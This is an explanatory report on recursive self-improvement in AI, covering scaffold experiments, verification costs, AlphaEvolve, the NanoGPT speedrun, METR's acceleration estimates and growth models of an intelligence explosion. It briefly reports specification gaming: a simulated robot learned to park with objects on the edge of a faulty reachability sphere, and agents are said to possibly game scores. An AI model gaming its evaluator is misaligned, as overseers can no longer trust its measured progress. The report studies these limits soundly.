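Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues looked for this pattern in practice. In one study, Claude Sonnet and a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had four rounds to solve each of 55 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench. The score was the share of a task's tests that the patch passed. The researchers wrote their own scorer, which failed 23 of 50 patches they knew to be correct. They then fixed the main faults and replaced some of the tasks.

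| | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gain in round 2 | 0.156 | 0.097 |
| Mean gain in round 3 | 0.068 | 0.036 |
| Mean gain in round 4 | 0.029 | 0.033 |
| Unsolved runs that improved in round 2 | 42% | 15% |
| In round 3 | 36% | 7% |
| In round 4 | 22% | 9% |

The mean gains may have shrunk partly because more tasks were already solved, rather than because the agents reached a fixed limit on what they could do. Solved tasks have no room to improve, but they are still included in the means as zeros. Of 275 Sonnet runs, the number with room to improve fell from 113 to 49. Among runs with room to improve, the share that improved fell more slowly than the mean gain, and for Haiku it rose slightly in the last round.

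Leaving out the solved tasks doesn't fully correct for this, because the tasks that remain in later rounds are harder. The loop also stopped working on tasks once it solved them, so the study lacks the data to plot a curve for the same tasks in every round.

Using a stronger model raised scores more than running extra rounds did. Sonnet's average final score was about 0.4 higher than Haiku's, while three more rounds raised Haiku's score by about 0.17.

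The other study covered 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at the researchers' own company. Each session had one or more commits (saved sets of changes), with less than four hours between consecutive commits. In 70% of the sessions with several commits, programmers added and deleted fewer lines as the session went on. Each commit typically changed about 77% as many lines as the one before.

But the same decline appeared in 9,395 sessions from 2021 and 2022, before the company's programmers used AI tools. The corresponding figure for those sessions was 86%. People often make large changes first and polish them later, which would explain the decline even if there were no limit on what an agent can reach. The amount of change is a poor measure of improvement, since a one-line fix at the end of a session may improve the program more than a thousand lines at the start.

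### When the score stops at 100%

A more basic objection is that gains on a capped score must eventually shrink, whatever the system does. Suppose an agent fails 40% of its tasks, then in three successive rounds cuts its failure rate to a half, a quarter and an eighth of what it was before each round. Its score rises by 20, 15 and then about 4.4 percentage points, even though each round removes a larger share of the remaining failures.

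| Round | Failure rate | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 60% | – |
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 20 points |
| 2 | 5% | 95% | 15 points |
| 3 | 0.6% | 99.4% | 4.4 points |

Each time, the agent eliminates a larger share of its remaining failures but gains fewer points. Shrinking gains on a benchmark are therefore weak evidence that the agent is running out of improvements.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that their proof depends on the score having a cap, which they compare to an exam scored out of a hundred. They still expect progress on an uncapped score, such as transactions per second, to level off because agents overfit to a fixed set of tests, the remaining improvements get harder to find, and agents may game the score. They haven't proved any of this, and gaming makes a score less accurate without limiting what a system can do.

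If a search can reach only a fixed set of programs, improvement can hit a ceiling even when the score has no cap. For example, a speed score has no upper limit, but any finite set of programs includes a fastest one for a given machine. However, the set may be too large for the ceiling to matter. In Langdon and Banzhaf's longest runs, evolution was still finding improvements, mostly tiny ones, when the computer ran out of memory.

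Shrinking gains don't prove there is a ceiling, either. The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, even though its terms shrink toward zero.

### What could raise the ceiling

A new tool can enlarge the reachable set while the model stays frozen. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues give the example of an agent working with a test that sometimes fails even when the code is right. If the agent writes a script that isolates the problem, it can check patches it couldn't check before and reuse the script in later rounds.

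A new kind of edit can have the same effect, as Langdon and Alexander found when they switched to the newer tool Magpie.

Retraining changes the model itself, which could raise the limit on what any scaffold can achieve with it. In a system called SEAL, for example, a model writes its own training data and learns from it. But SEAL's performance on earlier tasks declined as the updates accumulated, so retraining can also undo past gains.

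More attempts by the same agent only search further within the set of answers it can reach. A system that picks the best answer from several agents has a similar limit, because its result on any one task can't be better than the best answer one of them could have reached alone. It may still solve more tasks in total than any one agent, because different agents can be best at different tasks.

A majority vote also needs agents that fail on different tasks. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues had 30 sets of results from their Claude agents, and for 23 of the 55 tasks, a majority of those sets showed a failure. When agents using the same model voted, the vote did about as well as the average agent. Agents from different companies might have more varied failures, but the study included only Claude agents.

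The researchers assume that a frozen model limits how capable an agent can become, and that a better scaffold can bring the agent closer to that limit. If so, gains will eventually die out while the model stays frozen, but they could speed up before then. The researchers also point out that AI companies' safety policies mostly call for new assessments after further training, so these policies might miss a jump in capability from a new scaffold.

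Nobody has measured either assumption directly. The researchers propose an experiment, which they haven't run, that would keep the model the same and compare four scaffolds:

- The agent has no tools.
- It can run tests.
- It can run tests and search the code.
- It can also write new tools and keep them for later rounds.

Every agent would work on the same tasks for the same number of rounds, even after solving them. This would remove the main problems with the SWE-bench Lite study. The researchers would record the gain in each round and the agent's coverage, the share of tasks it solves at least once in a given number of attempts.

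Coverage, the share of tasks an agent solves at least once in a given number of attempts, helps to distinguish solving new tasks from solving the same tasks more reliably. Suppose a new tool raises an agent's chance of solving a task from 10% to 90%. The agent's success rate rises ninefold, but its coverage over 100 attempts hardly changes, because it would almost certainly have solved the task at least once without the tool. If the tool instead raises the chance from zero to 10%, coverage increases because the agent can now solve a task it couldn't solve before.

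If the hypothesis is right, coverage will level off with each of the first three scaffolds, at a higher point when a new tool extends the agent's reach. That point could rise during a run only with the fourth scaffold. If coverage is the same with all four, the hypothesis is wrong, at least for these tools.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's gains with a frozen model fit the hypothesis. But the higher score could mean either that the final agent solved tasks the first agent never could, or that it only solved the same tasks more reliably.

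### The cost of checking

Even when better versions are within reach, a system has to find out which ones they are. Suppose two agents each solve about half of their tasks, and a researcher wants to detect a difference of d between their success rates. By the usual statistical standards, this takes about 4/d² runs of each agent:

| True improvement | Runs needed for each agent |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 400 |
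| 5 points | 1,600 |
| 1 point | 40,000 |

Confirming an improvement half as large takes four times as many runs. Comparing the agents on the same tasks reduces the number of runs needed, sometimes by a lot, but small improvements still take more runs to confirm than large ones.

In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) measured how many tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, it takes to improve an agent. They gave agents a series of programming and command-line tasks, and scored each task before the agent could learn from it. They counted the tokens used on the tasks separately from those used to improve the agent.

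Three of the methods search for better versions and test them on earlier tasks. Meta-Harness and RRSI rewrite the agent's scaffold, while EvoSkill builds a library of skills. The researchers compared all three methods with an agent that never learns and one that keeps a short note. After every four tasks, the note-keeping agent revises its note using any recent failures and adopts the new version without testing it.

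| Method | Average accuracy | Cost of improvement, relative to cost of tasks | Share of improvement cost spent on checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 54% | 0 | – |
| Note | 59% | under 0.4% | 0 |
| Meta-Harness | 57% | 109–329% | 74.8% |
| EvoSkill | 55% | 144–393% | 78.1% |
| RRSI | 55% | 126–347% | 93.6% |

The averages cover two models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, on two sets of tasks. In all four combinations of model and task set, the three search methods spent more tokens on improvement than on the tasks. The note-keeping agent was at least as accurate and used 66–71% fewer tokens in total. In one case, EvoSkill spent 497 million tokens retesting versions it already had and 182 million on the 89 tasks themselves.

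When checking takes up this much of the cost, better proposals save little unless they also reduce the number of tests. By the reasoning behind Amdahl's law, making proposals free would cut RRSI's improvement cost by at most 6.4%.

Between 24% and 53% of the three methods' improvement cost went to versions that no later task used. Not all of this was wasted, because checking is meant to reject bad versions.

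The comparison also gave improvements little time to help. The programming tasks came in series of 15, and after each series the agents lost what they had learned, so even the first update could help with at most 11 more tasks. A company that runs an agent on thousands of similar tasks could spread the cost more widely. Still, the expensive methods would need to become more accurate than the note to justify their cost, and here they didn't.

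Checking hinders progress much less when a quick test gives a clear answer. A few timed runs may be enough to confirm that a program is twice as fast, but confirming that an agent solves one more task in a hundred may take thousands of runs.

### 123 rounds with a robot

Improvements can also pass their tests without enabling the whole system to do its main task. In *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, Wang (2026) had coding agents improve the software of a simulated kitchen robot for 123 rounds over several weeks. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and later GPT-6 Astra. They could write new skills for the robot and install other AI models for it to use. The robot never completed its main task, which was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge.

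The loop started well. The robot initially couldn't see the mustard or mayonnaise and mistook other objects for them. Once the evaluator, the code that judges each step, reported the real problem, an agent requested a model for choosing where to look. The agent then found a bug in that model, asked for a repair and built a working search skill.

Wang argues that a change helps only if the agent receives a correct description of the failure, can make the necessary fix, and has a test that can detect the improvement. The search problem met all three conditions after a person corrected the evaluator, but other problems didn't.

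The robot's vision models could find shelves but couldn't identify the top one. The agents tried to make up for this with geometric rules, until one skill had 33 adjustable thresholds in about 3,000 lines of code. Across 27 attempts, their fixes worked every time on one recorded scene and never on another.

A different kind of model, which combines vision and language, identified the right shelf in all four images that Wang tried. The loop had no procedure for switching to another kind of model, and the agents kept trying to repair the one they had. A person eventually suggested the switch and the agents installed new models, but the robot's code never called them.

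The task also had about 15 steps, and most attempts failed early. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, the robot completes all 15 in 3.5% of attempts. Making step 10 perfect would raise this to 4.4%, and only 13% of test runs would get far enough to try that step. Tests therefore provide little evidence about later steps, and improvements to those steps have little effect on the final result. Almost all the changes that the loop accepted were to perception, the first step. One improvement to the robot's grasp did better in repeated tests on new scenes, but the robot then went five rounds without completing any task.

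Faulty tests and records caused further trouble. For much of the run, the evaluator counted an object as reachable if it lay within a sphere around the base of the robot's arm. The robot learned to park with the object exactly on the sphere's edge, where the arm couldn't grasp it. The loop's memory also recorded some requests for new models as failed attempts, when in fact nobody had acted on them. This discouraged the agents from asking again.

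Only people could repair the evaluator, tests and memory. They made 113 such repairs, about twice the number of accepted changes from the agents. Increasing the agents' reasoning effort made no visible difference, but this was a single run with no controls, so Wang can't say whether a stronger agent would have completed the task.

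## How much does automated improvement of AI software speed up AI research?

A faster program can contribute to recursive self-improvement only if it shortens the training or testing of AI models, the time saved lets researchers try more ideas, and those ideas lead to better models, which can then write faster programs. Part of the gain can be lost at each step.

### From a faster kernel to a faster training run

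A published figure for the first link comes from AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes its two main parts. The generator, a language model, rewrites some of the best programs so far. The evaluator, which the user normally supplies, scores the results. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the generator combines a fast model, Gemini Flash, which explores many ideas, with a stronger one, Gemini Pro. A database stores the scored programs and picks which ones go into the next prompts. The loop is much like GEVO's, with language models in place of random edits.

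AlphaEvolve found a better way to split large matrix multiplications into smaller ones. This made an important kernel in Gemini 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Amdahl's law shows how much of the training time the kernel had taken up. If that share is p, then

p × (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.01, so p ≈ 0.053

The kernel must have taken about 5% of the training time, so even if AlphaEvolve had made it instantaneous, training would have been only about 5% shorter. A second 23% speedup of the same kernel would save about 0.8% of the original training time, because the kernel would already be taking less time to run.

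AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so improving Gemini can in principle improve AlphaEvolve too. But cutting training time by 1% shortens a 100-day run by only one day, and finishing a model a day earlier doesn't make it better at speeding up kernels. Saving engineers' time may matter more. Google DeepMind reports that optimizing a kernel now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work, which shortens each round of this kind of improvement.

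A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported more uses but no new figure for Gemini's training time. In two days, the system found better rules for what a cache should discard, a job that had taken people months. It also proposed a circuit that went into the next generation of TPUs, the chips Google designs for AI. Better chips speed up every part of training that runs on them, but designing and manufacturing them takes far longer than rewriting a kernel.

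Companies outside Google have reported much larger gains in training speed. According to Google DeepMind, the chemistry software company Schrödinger used AlphaEvolve to train models that predict the forces between atoms about four times as fast. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, quote engineers at the payments company Klarna, who used AlphaEvolve to double the speed of one of their largest training pipelines after trying nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks. AlphaEvolve could redesign Klarna's whole pipeline, whereas the 1% gain at Google came from a single kernel. Google's engineers had probably also left less room for improvement, as the expert had in GEVO's experiments on ADEPT.

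### Two years of the NanoGPT speedrun

Small gains can add up when many people work on the same code. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model (124 million parameters) to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight GPUs. The code for each record is public, so the next contestant can start from it.

A copy of the record list on Ecosyste.ms starts at 45 minutes in May 2024. By mid-January 2025 the record was just under three minutes. According to a post by Yiping Wang on Backlist's *@ypwang61*, a group called Recursive_SI cut it from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds in June 2026. Wang describes the work as "AI-for-AI".

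| Date | Record | Average time to halve the record since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| May 28, 2024 | 45 minutes | – |
| January 16, 2025 | 2.99 minutes | about 2 months |
| June 2026 | 77.3 seconds | about 14 months |

Training became 35 times as fast in two years, but most of the speedup came in the first eight months. After that, halving the training time took about seven times as long as it had before, even though AI coding tools had improved greatly. The dates of the records don't show how much work went into each one, so the effort per halving may have risen by more or less than a factor of seven.

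The later savings were mostly small. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives rough estimates of the time saved by 16 changes made in 2025. None saved more than 4 seconds, and together they saved about 28. Ten changed the model or how it learns, and saved 19 seconds in total. The other six were engineering improvements, such as fetching data in the background.

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turned the contest's history into 19 tasks for AI agents. In each task, an agent received the code for one record and had to reproduce the improvement that led to the next. Some agents also got hints, ranging from pseudocode to a description like one in a research paper. The models of mid-2025 struggled even with detailed hints.

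A year later, agents were setting records themselves. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks of work by Claude Code, running on Opus 4.7, and Codex, running on GPT-5.5. They entered a version of the contest where the goal is to reach the target in the fewest training steps. Contestants can change only the optimizer, which adjusts the model's weights during training, and related settings.

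The two agents ran about 10,000 experiments and used about 14,000 GPU hours. Claude's best result was 3,100 steps in its first session, 3,040 in a later one and 2,930 in the last. Human contestants had moved ahead with new methods before the last session, and the agents built on those methods. Claude's last result took 2% fewer steps than the best human result of 2,990.

In a separate session, Prime Intellect required every idea to be new. Both agents produced plenty of ideas, but none improved on the baseline. The agents were good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but they needed new human records to keep improving. They also rarely tried removing parts of their entries. When Prime Intellect had Claude test each part of its last entry, removing the harmful parts and retuning the rest saved about 20 steps.

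Prime Intellect considers these results a lower bound on what such agents can do, and stronger models have come out since. Still, a loop that depends on other people's ideas doesn't sustain itself. The agents' failure to find new ideas is weak evidence of a lasting limit, because they often tested an unfamiliar optimizer without first retuning basic settings such as the learning rate, and so may have rejected some good ideas.

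The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy got a larger gain from fewer experiments. In March 2026 he left an agent to tune nanochat, his own code for training small language models, for about two days. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the time to train a model as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11%. Each change saved about 0.6% on average. Karpathy had already tuned nanochat by hand, but it had not been through two years of public competition, so it probably had more room for improvement.

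### What eight times as much code is worth

Agents have a much larger role in the laboratories that build them. Anthropic reported that by May 2026, Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged. It also reported that the company's contributors each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated how much more research this represents. Writing code is only part of a researcher's job, which also includes choosing experiments, interpreting results and discussing them with colleagues. Kwa started with a standard economic model in which

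research output = (code)ᵃ × (other work)¹⁻ᵃ

Here a is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. If a is one half and the amount of other work stays the same, eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. Each additional line of code adds less research than the one before, because the other work does not grow with the code.

The result doesn't depend much on how easily code can substitute for other work, unless each unit of code requires a fixed amount of other work. In that case, even if coding took no time, researchers who had spent half their time on other work could only double it, so they could use only twice as much code. If they are writing eight times as much code and all of it is useful, the requirement can't be that strict.

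Some of the new code may not be useful, though. In an early 2025 METR experiment, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Researchers also write programs they would not have bothered with before, because writing them now takes so little effort. Kwa considers both problems plausible but still thinks AI coding tools have probably more than doubled researchers' output, though others at METR disagree.

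More work by researchers doesn't speed up progress by the same factor either, because they need computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

Combining this with Kwa's model gives a rough idea of how much of the increase in code reaches the end of the chain. The second column assumes that AI-written code needs 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, Kwa's central estimate from the 2025 experiment.

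| Relative to the period before AI tools | If all the code counts | If AI code is wordier |
|---|---|---|
| Useful code per person | 8.0 times | 4.4 times |
| Research labor per person | 2.8 times | 2.1 times |
| Software progress with the same computing power | 1.8 times | 1.5 times |

The exponents are guesses, and the table leaves out any help AI gives with the rest of a researcher's job. But the table shows why an eightfold increase in code can come with much less than an eightfold increase in progress.

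### Twice as fast at Anthropic

A more direct approach is to measure how quickly the models themselves are improving. METR did this for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

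The estimate depends a good deal on how METR analyzed the data. Other reasonable choices gave acceleration factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models gave 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

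METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speedup. On the main estimate, progress without AI's contribution would then be about 1.2 times as fast as before October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. But its reasons for crediting AI are mostly secret, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other AI developers. Outsiders therefore have to rely heavily on METR's judgment.

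Tadepalli puts AI's share of the speedup below 50%. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as for training the final models. If they become more productive, their company has good reason to give them more of it, since otherwise they will have ideas they can't test. With Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labor and computing power doubles the pace of progress, but doubling labor alone raises it by only 46%. The added computing power would then account for more than half of the speedup, even though AI prompted the company to add it.

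The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of comments begun in 2024, suggests that Anthropic's speedup in late 2025 might instead be a one-time benefit from reinforcement learning that OpenAI got a year earlier. OpenAI's progress became about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Coding agents were too weak at the time to explain that speedup, which was about the same size as Anthropic's.

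METR thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. It claims that progress is still fast now mostly because of AI, but there isn't enough public evidence to tell whether that is right.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, and AI could plausibly be the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold by July. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. A single lasting doubling of the pace would meet that threshold, even if progress accelerated no further.

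### Is the speedup itself growing?

A speedup of 1.9 over one year is consistent with very different futures. The table shows the pace in each half-year, relative to the pace before the speedup, for three made-up cases.

| Half-year | One lasting speedup | Growing speedup | Fading speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 5.1 | 1.0 |
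| Average, first year | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Average, second year | 1.9 | 4.2 | 1.05 |

The cases already differ in the second half-year, but six months may produce too few new models to tell them apart. Even with twice as much data, METR's interval for the whole year runs from 1.5 to 2.8.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists published estimates for Anthropic that rose during 2026 from at least 1.5 to about 1.7 and then about 1.9. These are successive estimates of the same change in pace, so the rise doesn't show that the speedup grew. The last increase came from adding internal models to the data.

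*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes results OpenAI published on how well 13 of its models predicted the company's own code after their initial training. The models' log-perplexity, which is lower when predictions are better, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. But the sevenfold figure comes from fitting two straight lines that meet in February 2026, so it describes a single speedup. It also doesn't separate AI's help from other possible causes, such as larger training runs.

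AI's contribution could still be growing even if the pace of progress held steady. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that progress comes from more computing power for training as well as from better software. For software alone to double the overall pace, it would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labor and experiments matter equally to software progress, researchers would have to get 4 to 9 times as much done (2² to 3²). They need still more help to keep the same pace as they use up the easier ideas, so Cotra estimates that they would currently have to get about 10 times as much done.

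This is much higher than the 2.8 from Kwa's simplest model, partly because Kwa counted only the effect of coding tools up to June. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that internal models make them about 12 times as productive, but people can misjudge their own productivity. In METR's 2025 experiment, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%.

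If Cotra is right, AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the doubled pace. Progress would speed up further only if AI's help grew faster than the remaining problems got harder. Cotra calculates that superintelligence could be less than a year away if the acceleration compounds, but the evidence for one doubling doesn't show that the acceleration will compound.

Tom Davidson, who studies the possibility of an intelligence explosion, reaches a similar view in *Updates from METR report* (2026). The doubling is evidence against the idea that a shortage of computing power would stop better research labor from having much effect. But that shortage could still become a problem later, and Davidson thinks the question "could go either way". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the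 next year. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of specific bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check that finding.

### What to measure

The most useful record would give the pace of progress over several successive periods, measured the same way each time. Epoch AI, the research group behind the capabilities index, has compared several curves that could describe such a record, including a straight line, a line with one or more breaks, and an exponential curve. A single lasting speedup should fit a line with one break, while a speedup that keeps growing should eventually be fit better by a curve that keeps getting steeper. At first, both may fit about equally well.

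The record would also need to include computing power, staff and the scale of training for each period. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Davidson gives a made-up example of a method that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient but very large ones 4 times as efficient. If a company adopts the method and then moves to larger runs, its software will seem to keep improving even though nobody has invented anything new. Testing each year's methods at the same few scales would reveal this.

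Figures for code output per person at Anthropic are available for several quarters, although they measure work rather than progress. Output was 2.5 times the 2021–2024 level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. By Kwa's square-root rule, research labor per person rose to 1.6, 2.4 and then 2.8 times its 2021–2024 level. AI's help was still growing, but the second increase was about half the first. Three quarters are too few to establish a trend, especially if the code was also becoming wordier.

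OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks a wider set of measures, including how researchers spend their time, how many experiments they run and how the company's models score on its own capabilities index. Comparing these over several years could show whether more code leads to more experiments, and whether more experiments lead to faster progress.

A laboratory could also test the feedback directly by having last year's AI and this year's AI each try to cut the training time of the same code by, say, 5%. If the newer AI needs less work to do this, AI is getting better at improving AI software. The same kind of comparison would suit self-modifying agents.

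That still wouldn't show that progress is compounding, because the code also gets harder to improve. The laboratory would need to compare how much work this year's AI needs to improve this year's code with how much last year's AI needed to improve last year's code. If the amount of work keeps falling over several years, the AI is getting better at improving code faster than the code is getting harder to improve.

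## What do models of an intelligence explosion require, and do these results supply it?

Economic models of an intelligence explosion use a single ratio to compare how fast AI gets better at research with how fast the research gets harder. Researchers have tried to measure this ratio in several kinds of software.

### The growth equation

Most of these models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general:

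dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

In the AI version, A is the efficiency of AI software. When A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much AI work. The left side is how fast A is rising, L is the amount of research labor, and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ describes how much extra labor helps. If λ is 0.65, doubling the number of researchers raises their output by only 57%, because some of them repeat each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A lowers the percentage growth rate by 29% unless more researchers join.

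Now suppose AI systems do all the research. The amount of labor is then the computing power that runs them, C, multiplied by their efficiency, so L = C·A. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A shows that, with fixed computing power, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth therefore speeds up as the software improves if λ is larger than β, which means the returns ratio, r = λ/β, is above 1. It slows down if λ is smaller than β.

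For example, let β be 0.5. Then λ = 0.35 gives r = 0.7, and λ = 0.65 gives r = 1.3. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, which is 11% longer in the first case and 10% shorter in the second.

| Doubling | Time at r = 0.7 | Time at r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 13.3 months | 10.8 months |
| 5th | 18.2 months | 7.9 months |
| 10th | 30.6 months | 4.7 months |
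| 20th | 86.5 months | 1.7 months |

At r = 1.3, infinitely many doublings fit into about ten years, so the equation predicts infinite efficiency by then. At r = 0.7, the software keeps improving without limit, but ever more slowly. A reinvestment factor k below 1, by contrast, puts a ceiling on the total gain.

The letter r has another meaning in some of this literature. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord uses it for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. Under his definition, the two cases in the table have r = 0.85 and r = 1.15. The threshold is 1 under both definitions, but the values are not interchangeable.

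### Measured returns to software research

When software efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the first rate divided by the second, or the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) shows how misleading this shortcut can be. The efficiency of the chess program Stockfish grew by 55% a year and research effort by 23%, which suggests that r is 2.4. But progress was not steady, because efficiency jumped in 2020 when developers added a neural network. Fitting the equation to the full history gave an r of only 0.83.

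| Software | Measure of research effort | Estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | tests run | 0.83 | about 0.6–1.1 |
| Linear programming | authors publishing | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Computer vision | authors publishing | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | authors publishing | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers (for logic problems) | authors publishing | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |

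The last four estimates each rest on a single average rate of progress over several years. Only the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, and the data behind it are among the roughest. For that estimate, Erdil and colleagues took a published finding that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware, and assumed from Moore's law that efficiency had doubled every two years.

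The efficiency measures don't all match the model either. The vision figure measures how much computing power training takes, and the reinforcement learning figure measures how much experience a program needs to learn a task. The model requires a measure of how much computing power it takes to run AI systems, because that determines how many AI researchers the same chips can support. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* puts the most weight on Stockfish and concludes that the evidence for r above 1 is not strong.

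An r above 1 can still mean slow acceleration. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, sets r at 1.25 for software, with λ at 0.4 and β at 0.32. With these values in the standard equation, each doubling would take 5% less time than the one before. If the first took a year, the tenth would take seven months.

All of these estimates come from research that people mostly did themselves. Stockfish is the closest to automated program improvement, because a network of computers tests the changes that developers propose. The Stockfish estimate of 0.83 uses the number of tests as its measure of effort, so it describes the return to more testing when people supply the ideas.

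A machine search over changes to a single program has a far lower return. In the earlier example of picking the best of many tries, raising the number of candidates from 1,000 to 10,000 made the best one about 1.2% faster. That is 3.3 doublings of effort for less than a fiftieth of a doubling in speed, or an r of about 0.005. For r to get near 1, an improver has to keep finding new programs to start from or new kinds of change.

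### How long each round takes

The equation allows infinitely many doublings in ten years because it treats improvement as continuous. Real improvements come in rounds, since someone has to build and test each new version before it can help with the next. Ord works out what difference this makes. If round n takes a time Tₙ, the time for infinitely many rounds is

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + …

Growth can become infinite in a finite time only if this sum is finite and the gains add up without limit. Ord cites a 1985 thought experiment by Ray Solomonoff in which AI researchers double the speed of computers, including the ones they run on. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then half a year, and so on, and the sum is four years.

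If every round takes at least some minimum time, even one second, only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period. Each round adds a finite amount, so growth can't become infinite in that time, however large the gains are. Even if the rounds shrink toward zero length, they may not shrink fast enough for growth to become infinite in a finite time. For example, rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, add up to an infinite time.

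The result matters for what happens once rounds stop getting shorter, even though hardly anyone expects infinite growth. Suppose a round takes 100 days, 40 for research and 60 for training and testing a new model, and each round doubles A. If the research time halves every round, the rounds take 100, 80, 70 and 65 days and approach 60. Growth speeds up at first, then settles at about six doublings a year, which multiplies A by about 68. To go faster, the AI would also have to shorten training and testing. More efficient training could do that, unless the laboratory used the savings to train a larger model.

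The loops that might contribute to an intelligence explosion have very different generation times:

| What the loop improves | Time per round |
|---|---|
| An agent's scaffold (ELITE) | about 30 minutes |
| An agent's scaffold (AIDE²) | about 2 hours |
| An agent's scaffold (Darwin Gödel Machine) | about 4 hours |
| A large model's initial training | months |
| The technology for making chips | decades |

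The first three figures are averages from the experiments with self-modifying agents, and the last two are Ord's rough estimates. The fastest loops change only the scaffold, which is the code around a frozen model, and Ord expects them to run out of improvements quickly unless other parts of the AI improve too. Short rounds in scaffold experiments are therefore weak evidence of how fast AI as a whole could improve. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report how long their training rounds take.

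### Explosion, flatline or something in between?

Yudkowsky's prediction that self-improvement should either flatline or take off fits the standard equation well, because steady exponential growth requires r to be exactly 1, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

Generation times weaken the argument, because a minimum round length can turn accelerating growth into steady growth without any such coincidence. But a steady 68-fold improvement every year would be far faster than the human-scale progress that Yudkowsky thought unlikely. The "flatline" half of the prediction has a bigger problem, because an r below 1 rules out lasting acceleration at fixed computing power but still allows software to improve a great deal before progress becomes slow. In the table of doublings, software becomes 32 times as efficient in about six years at r = 0.7, compared with four years at r = 1.3.

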